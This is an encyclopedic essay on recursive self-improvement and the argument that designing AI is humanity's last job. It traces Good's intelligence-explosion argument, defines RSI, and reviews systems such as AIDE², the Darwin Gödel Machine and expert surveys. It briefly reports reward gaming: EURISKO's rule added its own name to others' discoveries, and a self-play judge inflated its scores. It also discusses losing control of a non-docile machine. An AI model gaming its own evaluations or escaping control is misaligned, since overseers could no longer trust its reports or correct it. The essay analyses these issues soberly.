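# Recursive self-improvement and the idea that designing AI is the last job

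## The argument that a machine could design better machines

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next ones. Mathematicians began to discuss the possibility in the 1940s, when the first electronic computers were still under construction. Much of the interest in RSI comes from what it would mean for human work. If machines became better than people at designing AI, they might go on to produce machines that could do every other job, with no further invention by humans. Under this last-job argument, designing AI is the last job humans need to do.

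The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It remained speculation for decades, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research and development, and that AI systems already write most of the companies' code.

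### How companies build AI systems

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers write a training algorithm that sets these numbers automatically. It feeds examples to the network, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a huge collection drawn largely from the internet. Training requires an algorithm, data and compute, which is the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, and Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can occupy them for three months or more.

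After this stage, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. People write demonstrations of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Staff then test the model for ability, reliability and dangerous skills. To turn it into an agent, engineers connect it to software that lets it run code, read files and search the web. The agent looks at the result of each action and chooses the next step until the task is done. Such an agent can also work on the training code of its own successor.

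People who design AI spend little time on anything that looks like invention. A researcher who suspects that some change to the algorithm would let a network learn as much from less compute codes the change, trains a few small models with it and a few without, and compares their training curves. The researcher then judges whether the gain will hold at full size, because a full-size trial would tie up a large part of the company's chips. Colleagues clean data, write practice problems with automatic checkers, look for the bug that ruined a training run, keep thousands of chips working in step, read transcripts of the model's mistakes, and decide which experiments get the chips. Designing AI therefore includes programming, experiment, judgement and a good deal of administration, and a machine might take over some of these long before others.

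Other companies do most of the work of making the chips. Chan and colleagues separate these hardware advances from software advances, meaning better data, algorithms, code and research processes. The distinction matters for any feedback loop because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

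### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, and in the early 1960s he was considering what it would take to build a machine with human abilities. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argued that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

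The argument skips a step, because a machine that is better than people at design is not by definition able to design something better than itself. Presumably the reasoning is that people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is a far better designer than people are, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself. That is plausible for the first round of improvement, but it leaves open whether the second machine would improve on the first by as much, and whether a third would improve on the second at all.

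Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Obedience alone would not meet this condition, because the machine must also explain how people can keep control of it. Good therefore expected humans to need the machine's help with the problem it creates. If the machine were not docile, it might still be the last invention people make, because they could lose control of it.

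Good was ambivalent about the outcome throughout. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and a few pages later Good suggested that such a machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", or 10<sup>17</sup> pounds. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant.

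Good replied to two objections. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to produce human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

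Good's 1965 paper was his third attempt at the argument. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), an IBM research report, had already made the last-job argument in nearly its present form: a good enough machine could design a better one, people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) sketches the route. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected explosive progress to follow, which he defined in a note as "far faster than has ever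 occurred before in any science".

Good's dates for the first ultraintelligent machine were badly wrong. In his 1962 essay he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000. These errors are evidence that he misjudged how hard the machine would be to build, but they aren't evidence either way about what it would do once it existed.

### Turing, von Neumann and seed AI

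Parts of this argument predate Good. Alan Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, divided the staff of a planned computer into "masters", who would write its programs, and "servants", who would feed it punched cards and repair it. He expected the machine to take over from both. It could replace even the masters because, once any technique becomes routine, somebody can write a program to carry it out. Turing thought the masters might resist by wrapping their work in mystery and "well chosen gibberish". He also imagined a computer that changed its own instructions beyond recognition and ended up doing its original task far more efficiently. But he kept his expectations low, reasoning that no person adds very much to the body of knowledge and that there was no reason to expect more of a machine. By 1951 he was less relaxed. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a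 remark in which he allowed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, who would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power.

John von Neumann, lecturing in Illinois in December 1949, addressed a more basic worry, that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. An automaton that builds another has to contain a full description of it plus the rules for assembling it, so it seems the builder must be the more complex of the two. Yet evolution has produced elaborate organisms from simple ones. Von Neumann proposed that automata below some critical number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, build simpler automata, while those above it can build others more complex and more capable than themselves, and the process "can become explosive".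 He admitted that this idea would stay vague until somebody defined complexity properly. His lecture removes an objection in principle to machines that build better machines, but it doesn't address how fast they would do it.

Histories of the subject often cite a different remark, by John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology that touched on an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. The novelist and computer scientist Vinge pointed out in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

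Eliezer Yudkowsky made the next real change to the argument. He coined the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. In a mailing-list message, he described such an AI making itself more intelligent, using the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continuing until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to invent nanotechnology and build more hardware. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) lists this self-redesign as one of several reasons why AI might pass far beyond the human level very quickly, along with the option of adding hardware and the speed of transistors relative to neurons.

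Good's machine starts an intelligence explosion because it is better than people at everything, including designing machines. A seed AI only needs to be good at redesigning AI, and LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes it as starting from minimal intelligence. This starting point is much easier to reach, but it makes the argument harder to complete, because nobody can assume that the machine that starts the process is also good at other jobs, such as medicine or plumbing.

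The abilities of a modern network lie mostly in its trained parameters, so a system that only improved its own source code, as Yudkowsky pictured, would leave them unchanged. To improve on itself, it would have to run experiments, prepare data and train a successor, as an AI company does. Whether that still counts as *self*-improvement is disputed. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips of a single leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

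### The argument in four premises

Put together from these sources, the last-job argument runs as follows.

1. Designing AI is work that a machine could do.
2. A better designer builds a still better one, and the gains are large enough and quick enough to compound.
3. The systems that result can take over all other work.
4. The arrival of such a designer therefore decides what happens to the economy and to human safety.

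Good argued at length only for the claim that a machine could do the designing. Most of his 1965 paper is a theory of how a large artificial neural network might store meanings, recall them and learn through reinforcement, which he offered as a reason to think an ultraintelligent machine is possible. Such a machine would be good at design by definition. Present-day systems are better at some tasks than others, and which parts of a researcher's job they can do is not a matter of definition. Chan and colleagues instead give practical reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work: it is largely digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it brings a commercial advantage, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows.

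Good assumed that the gains compound. But a process can keep improving for ever and still gain little in total. Suppose each machine designs a successor, and the first is 10 per cent better than its designer, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, with each gain half the one before. The total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. If every gain stays at 10 per cent, capability doubles roughly every seven generations without limit, and whether that amounts to an explosion depends on how long a generation takes. Good's paper does not show which case is the real one. J. S. Hall points out that even if humans can build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can build another equal, it does not follow that either is capable of unbounded self-improvement. In his 1962 essay, Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain with too many neurons might be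 impossible to organise. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, but did not pursue the question further.

I. J. Good needed little further argument to conclude that machines would take over all other work. A machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity can by definition do every intellectual job, and he supposed that the machines would design low-grade robots for physical labour, which would put people out of work. Anyone who starts from a system that is good mainly at AI research has to argue that machines would take over other work too. They also have to say what "last job" means, since people may keep jobs that machines can do.

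Good asserted that an intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", but his proviso that the machine be docile is hard to reconcile with the idea that its arrival settles the outcome. If the outcome depends on whether the machine is docile, then much depends on what its builders did beforehand. Good had made this point in 1959, when he wrote that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

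## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Good assumed that a machine able to design a better machine would set off a long chain of improvements. Researchers now use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for programs that correct their own answers, software that speeds up the training of a language model, and companies that use AI to write code. Only some of these could start such a chain.

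### Four kinds of improvement

Suppose a language model is working on a programming problem. It could improve in four ways.

1. It gets better at the task. Its first program fails, it reads the error message, and its second program works.
2. It keeps the gain. It saves a note about the mistake, or engineers train it on the corrected program, so that it does better on similar problems next week.
3. It improves the next system. It writes practice problems, engineers train a successor on them, and the successor is a better programmer.
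4. It becomes better at improving. The successor also writes better practice problems than the old model could, so a model trained on them gains more.

Only the last of these is recursive in the strict sense. The others can continue for years while people, or a program that never changes, supply all of the ability to improve. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the word "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes, and warn that a better agent need not be a better improver. In symbols, one round of improvement is

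X<sub>k+1</sub> = U<sub>k</sub>(X<sub>k</sub>, F<sub>k</sub>)

where X<sub>k</sub> is the system after k rounds, F<sub>k</sub> is the feedback on it, such as test scores, and U<sub>k</sub> is the improver. In most published systems the improver is the same in every round, so X gets better and U does not. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) reserves the name RSI for loops that also revise the improver between rounds.

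The revised improver must also be better than the old one, and it may be worse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a "swap test" that would show which is better. Researchers apply the old and new improvers to the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare the results. The starting system must be the same because a later improver normally works on a better system, so its results look good even if it contributed nothing. The budget must be the same because more computing time allows more attempts.

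A system could pass the swap test without causing an intelligence explosion. Chen and colleagues treat compounding as a separate claim, which would need repeated swap tests showing that the improver gets better by increasing amounts. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment with learned optimisers, which are neural networks that adjust the parameters of other networks. The optimisers started from random settings and trained one another, and as they improved, they sped up their own training. This looks like recursion in the strict sense, but its effects did not extend beyond a small experiment.

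*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of how such loops could behave, uses the term RSI "very inclusively". The term covers loops in which humans still do almost all of the work, AI that edits its own files, AI that builds an entirely new system, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. By this definition, RSI has already begun in a small way. Ord's examples include AI that found a more efficient method of multiplying matrices and AI that helps write the code for new AI systems.

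The two usages conflict less than they seem to. The strict test is whether the improver itself gets better, while Ord's definition mainly loosens the requirement on who does the work. An AI company in which people did nine-tenths of the research could pass the strict test if each new model made the whole organisation better at building the next model than the old one would have. A program could also run for a week with no human help and fail the test, because the part that does the improving never changed. Autonomy and recursion are separate properties, but people making claims about RSI often present evidence of one as evidence of the other.

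Both definitions have drawbacks. Ord's covers almost any technology whose products help to make it, so the existence of RSI in this sense implies very little about the future. The strict one is hard to apply to leading models, where it would matter most, because a swap test would require a company to develop the model's successor twice from the same point, once with the old system's help and once with the new system's.

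### Chips and AlphaEvolve

Engineers have long designed computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, and AI now does part of the design work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind on how AI might progress beyond the human level, counts AI-assisted hardware design among the weak loops that are arguably already running. A better chip design is a gain at a task, the gain lasts, and it goes into the machines used to design the next chip. The new chip is also a slightly better improver, because the same design program runs faster on it. But improving chips also depends on people, who still direct the work, and on manufacturing, which remains slow. Chips therefore easily meet the first three conditions but only partly meet the strict one.

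AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on software as well. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes candidate programs. An automatic evaluator scores them, and an evolutionary search keeps the better ones and builds on them. The Chinese business and technology site Huxiu's article *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind applied the method to scheduling work in data centres, to chip design and to AI training. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, making Gemini's training more efficient also makes it easier to replace AlphaEvolve's main component.

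AlphaEvolve improves at tasks, the improvements last, and some of them help to build the next model. It falls short of the strict test because, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes, it improves the product but keeps its own search procedure fixed. A better Gemini inside the same procedure may well propose better programs, which would make AlphaEvolve as a whole a better improver. But faster training doesn't by itself produce a better Gemini. A company that trains the same model for less money has the same model, unless it spends the saving on a larger one or on more experiments. To find out whether AlphaEvolve has become a better improver, somebody would have to run it with the old Gemini and the new one on the same problems.

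### Programs that rewrite themselves

Other researchers have tried to build programs that can change how they improve themselves. Douglas Lenat built an early example, EURISKO, in 1981. It used rules of thumb that it could create, alter and rate, including the rules for altering rules. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language history of the field, recounts that EURISKO won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981, and won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. One of its rules also reached nearly the highest internal rating without discovering anything, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a discovery. EURISKO's ratings were therefore not a reliable guide to whether its changes to itself helped.

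By contrast, the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the change would bring higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Utility is a number that measures success at whatever goal the designer has set. If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep looking for other rewrites, so the proof has to show that making this change now is better than continuing to look. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain that one such proof covers every higher level, so the machine doesn't need separate proofs that the change improves the improver, the improver of the improver, and so on.

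In theory, the Gödel machine can meet all four conditions, but it doesn't have to meet the last. A rewrite that speeds up the task without changing the search for rewrites could still meet the proof requirement. Genewein and colleagues point out that the design needs complete knowledge of itself and is subject to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof, so the machine might have to reject a useful change because it couldn't prove the change was useful. A worse difficulty in practice is that nobody knows how to prove that a given edit will make a large neural network, or an agent built around one, better at its work. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that such proofs are generally impractical, and that later systems run tests instead.

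The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best known of these. It starts with a coding agent that edits its own code, meaning the tools and instructions around the language model. The system tests each new version's programming ability and keeps an archive of versions. Later versions can descend from any in the archive, so a line of development that looks poor at first isn't lost. Its score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages.

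The Darwin Gödel Machine improves at its task, keeps the changes and starts later rounds from them. It arguably also gets better at improving itself, because editing an agent's code is a programming job and a better programmer should be better at editing its own code. But the programming score is a proxy for that ability, as Srikanth and colleagues point out, and being good at fixing bugs in other people's software may not carry over to redesigning an agent. Zhang and colleagues add that the system still depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people wrote.

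A successor called Hyperagents can also rewrite the routine that proposes the rewrites. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports two comparisons. In the first, the system designed reward functions for a four-legged robot, and scored 0.372 when its improver could change and 0.213 when it could not, with five runs of each. This supports letting the improver change, though Chen and colleagues do not think comparing whole runs is enough to show that the final improver is better than the first. The second comparison is closer to a swap test. Researchers froze the evolved improver and applied it to grading Olympiad-level mathematics, where it produced an improvement of 0.630 and the initial improver produced none. This is evidence for strict recursion in a narrow setting, but it compares only one later improver with an earlier one, so it cannot show whether another round would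 produce an equal gain.

### An agent that rewrote another for eight days

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, comes closer to the work of AI researchers. Srikanth and colleagues built it from two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code's score on a given measure within a fixed dollar budget. The tasks include training models, solving hard scheduling-type puzzles and improving the prompts and memory of other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the first agent's code and past grades and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent then attempts all the tasks, and AIDE² grades it on data the agent has not seen. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

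Over eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's own production agent, which its engineers had spent two years developing. In two more complete runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. Many of the changes were ones a competent engineer might make. The original agent kept refining the highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies and replaces the full history with a short summary, which made the typical prompt seven times shorter on one benchmark and about fifty times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget covers more attempts.

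The gains extended beyond the tasks used for selection. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which no selection task had covered. The researchers also measured how often the agents made code look faster in isolation without a matching gain in real use. This rate fell from 55 per cent to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the production agent.

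Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. The eight-day run doesn't meet the strict definition, because the agent that improved never did any of the rewriting. Weco's production agent did all of it in the outer loop, using Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable language model than the Gemini 3 Flash used by the agents it rewrote. Calling this "self" improvement isn't absurd, since the two agents share a basic design, but neither language model changed.

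The researchers knew this and ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps, put it in charge of the outer loop, and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each ran three times for 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The evolved agent got near its final level in about 20 steps and the production agent in about 40. That difference would matter if it held up, but the runs varied too much to support a conclusion, and more runs would have been prohibitively expensive. AIDE² convincingly meets the first three conditions, but it is unknown whether it meets the strict one.

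### What the surveys find

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) surveys self-training, agents that edit themselves and automated research. It finds systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but no loop that reliably accelerates. Zhang and colleagues use Roman Yampolskiy's older distinction between weak RSI, which improves performance within a fixed framework, and strong RSI, which improves the ability to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong RSI.

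Part of the reason is that few people have tested this properly. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, found in a search that closed in October 2026, that describe their own systems as RSI. Of these, 26 claim to have produced a better improver, and 23 of the 26 report some relevant comparison. Only four compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. Only 22 per cent of the 90 studies repeated the full loop at least twice and checked the results independently, so some of the reported successes may be lucky runs. Such weak testing can't settle the question either way. We can also learn little from these studies about the AI companies, whose use of AI in their own research is on a different scale.

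*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper published in September 2026 by 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also classifies these systems, using five levels based on how much of the process the AI controls. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), an AI at Level 1 carries out upgrades that humans designed. At Level 2 it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3 it chooses what to learn next, and at Level 4 it manages how it adapts after release. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers placed 75.4 per cent of 491 existing papers at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 per cent, about 29 papers, at Level 5.

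Those 29 papers are not 29 cases of successful recursion, because a system at Level 5 can change how it improves but might do so badly, as EURISKO did. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the scheme separately distinguishes structural recursion from effective recursion, which seems to address this problem. The Chinese paper's title is also bolder than its contents, since even at Level 5 people may still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to computing resources and veto a release.

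Some critics reserve the term for systems with more autonomy. In Der Spiegel (2026), Yang argues that a truly self-improving system would need only a single instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out all the smaller steps alone. Humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, so on this view RSI has not arrived. This standard is sensible for judging when people can leave the process, but it is too demanding for judging whether AI progress is speeding up further progress, because that can happen while people are still involved.

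### What "self" refers to

Most of the systems above improve an AI by changing code. Genewein and colleagues argue that this is only one of three mechanisms. The first is design improvement, which changes the code, the training method or the chips, and which they liken to genetic evolution. The second is data improvement, which they liken to culture. An AI uses computing time to produce proofs, software tools or worked solutions, and later systems learn from them without repeating the work. The third is specialisation among many agents, which lets a group do the same work with fewer resources and use the rest to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether specialisation will matter much, since today's agents are mostly copies of one general model with different instructions.

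AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program from 2017, shows how far a system can improve through data alone. Its neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations finds better ones, and training pushes the network towards those. The improved network then guides a better search. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go while its code stayed the same. Whether it passes the strict test depends on what counts as the improver. AlphaZero never improved its training code, but it repeatedly improved the network that guides the search, within the limits of a board game.

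Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is supposed to be. One could object that no self improves, because a company trains a new network with new parameters, using people, data and chips that were never part of the old one. Genewein and colleagues have an answer in a footnote, where they call the word "purely structural" and say it means only that the process refers back to itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about Good's idea, which concerned feedback in technological development and did not require one program to rewrite its own code. The loop can run through AI agents, humans, automatic tests and data centres, as long as the results of one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

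This reply addresses the wording but not Salvaggio's practical worry. Something still has to supply the signal that separates a better system from a worse one, and a closed loop without varied input may degrade. Chen and colleagues mention a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test did not change. AIDE²'s gains are credible largely because its signal came from hidden data on tasks that Weco had chosen. So the most convincing examples do not count as self-improvement if "self" implies that a system can do without outside standards.

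Zhang and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous self-improver must have access to an adequate description of itself, much as von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton carries a tape with its own plans. They say there is no evidence that current language models have such access. Their hypothesis could explain why models are poor at correcting themselves unaided, but it doesn't obviously constrain an AI company. A company can train a successor from code, data and a training procedure without any person or machine understanding the old model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues might class that as improvement with outside scaffolding, but Good's argument requires only that the successor be a better designer.

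## Three meanings of "the last job"

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people *need* to make. Later writers have turned this into at least three claims about jobs and often switch between them without saying so.

1. AI design is the last job that machines take over, either because it is the hardest or because everything else falls with it.
2. AI design is the last job that humans need to do, because machines can handle whatever comes after it.
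3. Some other job is the last one that humans still do.

Jury service shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose machines learn to weigh evidence better than any juror, and some years later learn to design AI, but the public refuses to accept a verdict from a machine. Jury service might then be the last job humans do, even though machines could do it before they could design AI and it doesn't strictly require a human.

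### What AI researchers expected

Most of the evidence on when machines will take over AI design, compared with other jobs, comes from surveys of AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied in the spring of 2016. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do each of four jobs better and more cheaply than people. They also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. Some gave the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent, while others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the median answers.

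| What machines could do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% |
| An occupation among the last to go | 100 | 3.5% |
| All occupations | 90 | 3% |

AI researcher came last of the four jobs by a wide margin. But four jobs is a short list, and the respondents expected plenty of work to remain afterwards, since their median date for automating all occupations was 40 years later. They seem to have expected AI research to be automated late, but not to be the last job or to take the others with it.

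The forecasts are unreliable. People who gave a date put the chance of machines doing AI research within 50 years at 50 per cent, while people who gave a probability put it at 10 per cent. The median date for all occupations is ten years earlier than the median date for one of the last occupations, which makes no sense. Grace and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer and grouped them by where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to take over AI research in 109 years and all jobs in 104, even though AI research is one of those jobs.

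The researchers repeated the survey in 2022 and, on a larger scale, in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, 15 per cent of those the researchers reached. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group answered the same question about every occupation. The researchers told both groups to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

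The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist largely of tasks, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the question about occupations had also just thought about surgeons, truck drivers and AI researchers one at a time, which may have brought particular obstacles to mind. Or they may have estimated when employers would replace everyone, despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes a similar mistake when it describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

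The respondents' own suggestions for the last occupation give some support to the idea that AI design will be automated late. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. But the respondents were computer scientists, who know the difficulties of their own work better than those of nursing, and they had just answered a question about AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in the 2025 journal version of the same paper that the forecast date for AI researchers was earlier in 2023 than in 2016, while the dates for the other three jobs were later.

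At least one forecast in the 2023 survey already looks too slow. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by about 2042 a machine could carry out a machine-learning study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of such a conference. Workshops have lower standards, so the system has not quite met the milestone, but it came close well before 2042.

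The surveys also touched on whether other work would follow. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20 per cent within two years of machines mastering every task, and 80 per cent within 30 years.

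Newer evidence of this kind is scarce. As of early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treats the 2023 answers as the latest large expert survey. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of experts, but its headline result concerns the overall pace of AI. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average panellist expected 23 per cent of the panel to say that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario, then corrected it because the panellists were forecasting how their colleagues would vote.

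### Why AI design could be one of the first jobs to go

The LessWrong post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* begins with its author's old opinion that AI development was "obviously" the last job machines would take over, because AI that could develop AI could then automate everything else. This reasoning doesn't quite support the conclusion, because it implies that the other jobs would be automated after AI development. AI development would be last only if they followed almost instantly.

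The author came to doubt that they would. Current methods need a great deal of data, and for many jobs that data would be slow to collect even if AI did the collecting. It may also have to come from the people who do those jobs, who might stall as long as they can to protect their livelihoods. AI developers, by contrast, accept the risk to their own skills and automate whatever they can, and the work they know best is AI development.

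Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the four features of AI research mentioned earlier, though the features do not support it equally. AI research is digital and needs no robots, which helps explain why it might be automated before plumbing, but bookkeeping and translation are digital too. Clear measures of success matter more. An agent can change a training program, run it, and see within hours whether the error went down, whereas Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

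Even so, only part of the job can be scored automatically. A company can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but it has no such test for whether a line of research should get next year's chips. Machines could therefore take over much of AI research early and still need people for the rest.

The other two features, the competitive advantage and the data on their own workflows, are more specific to AI companies. An accounting firm that automates accounting produces accounts more cheaply, but an AI company that automates AI research gets a better product and can develop the next one faster. It also already has the code, the experimental records and the staff who can explain them, so it doesn't need to persuade a hospital or a law firm to hand over its records. This answers both worries in the LessWrong post, about missing data and reluctant workers.

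The survey respondents may have been right that AI research is harder than surgery. Machines could still master it sooner, because companies have more data, more motive and quicker feedback. A forecast that ranks jobs only by difficulty leaves out these factors.

The order may also be less sharp than either side assumes. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based tasks, drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks. Performance mostly rose across many tasks at once. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025.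 If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

On that evidence, AI research might be automated only shortly before other desk work. But the 2030 forecast is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", which is a low standard for research, and the study covers no physical work. It also describes general progress, while AI companies have good reason to put extra effort into automating their own research.

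### The last job humans need to do

The claim that humans will have no jobs left that they need to do after designing AI can be true even if AI design is the first job to be automated. Its defenders have gradually reduced what the machine must be able to do. Good's machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, required less in his 2021 essay series *The Most Important Century*. He described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which is AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky thought this would be enough to transform the world even if the AI was worse than humans at other things.

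Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automating AI research is enough to start an intelligence explosion, and that AI researchers can do their jobs entirely on computers. He was responding to critics who said AI could not soon do everything because robotics is hard and biology needs laboratories. He expected the resulting superintelligent systems to solve robotics and the rest.

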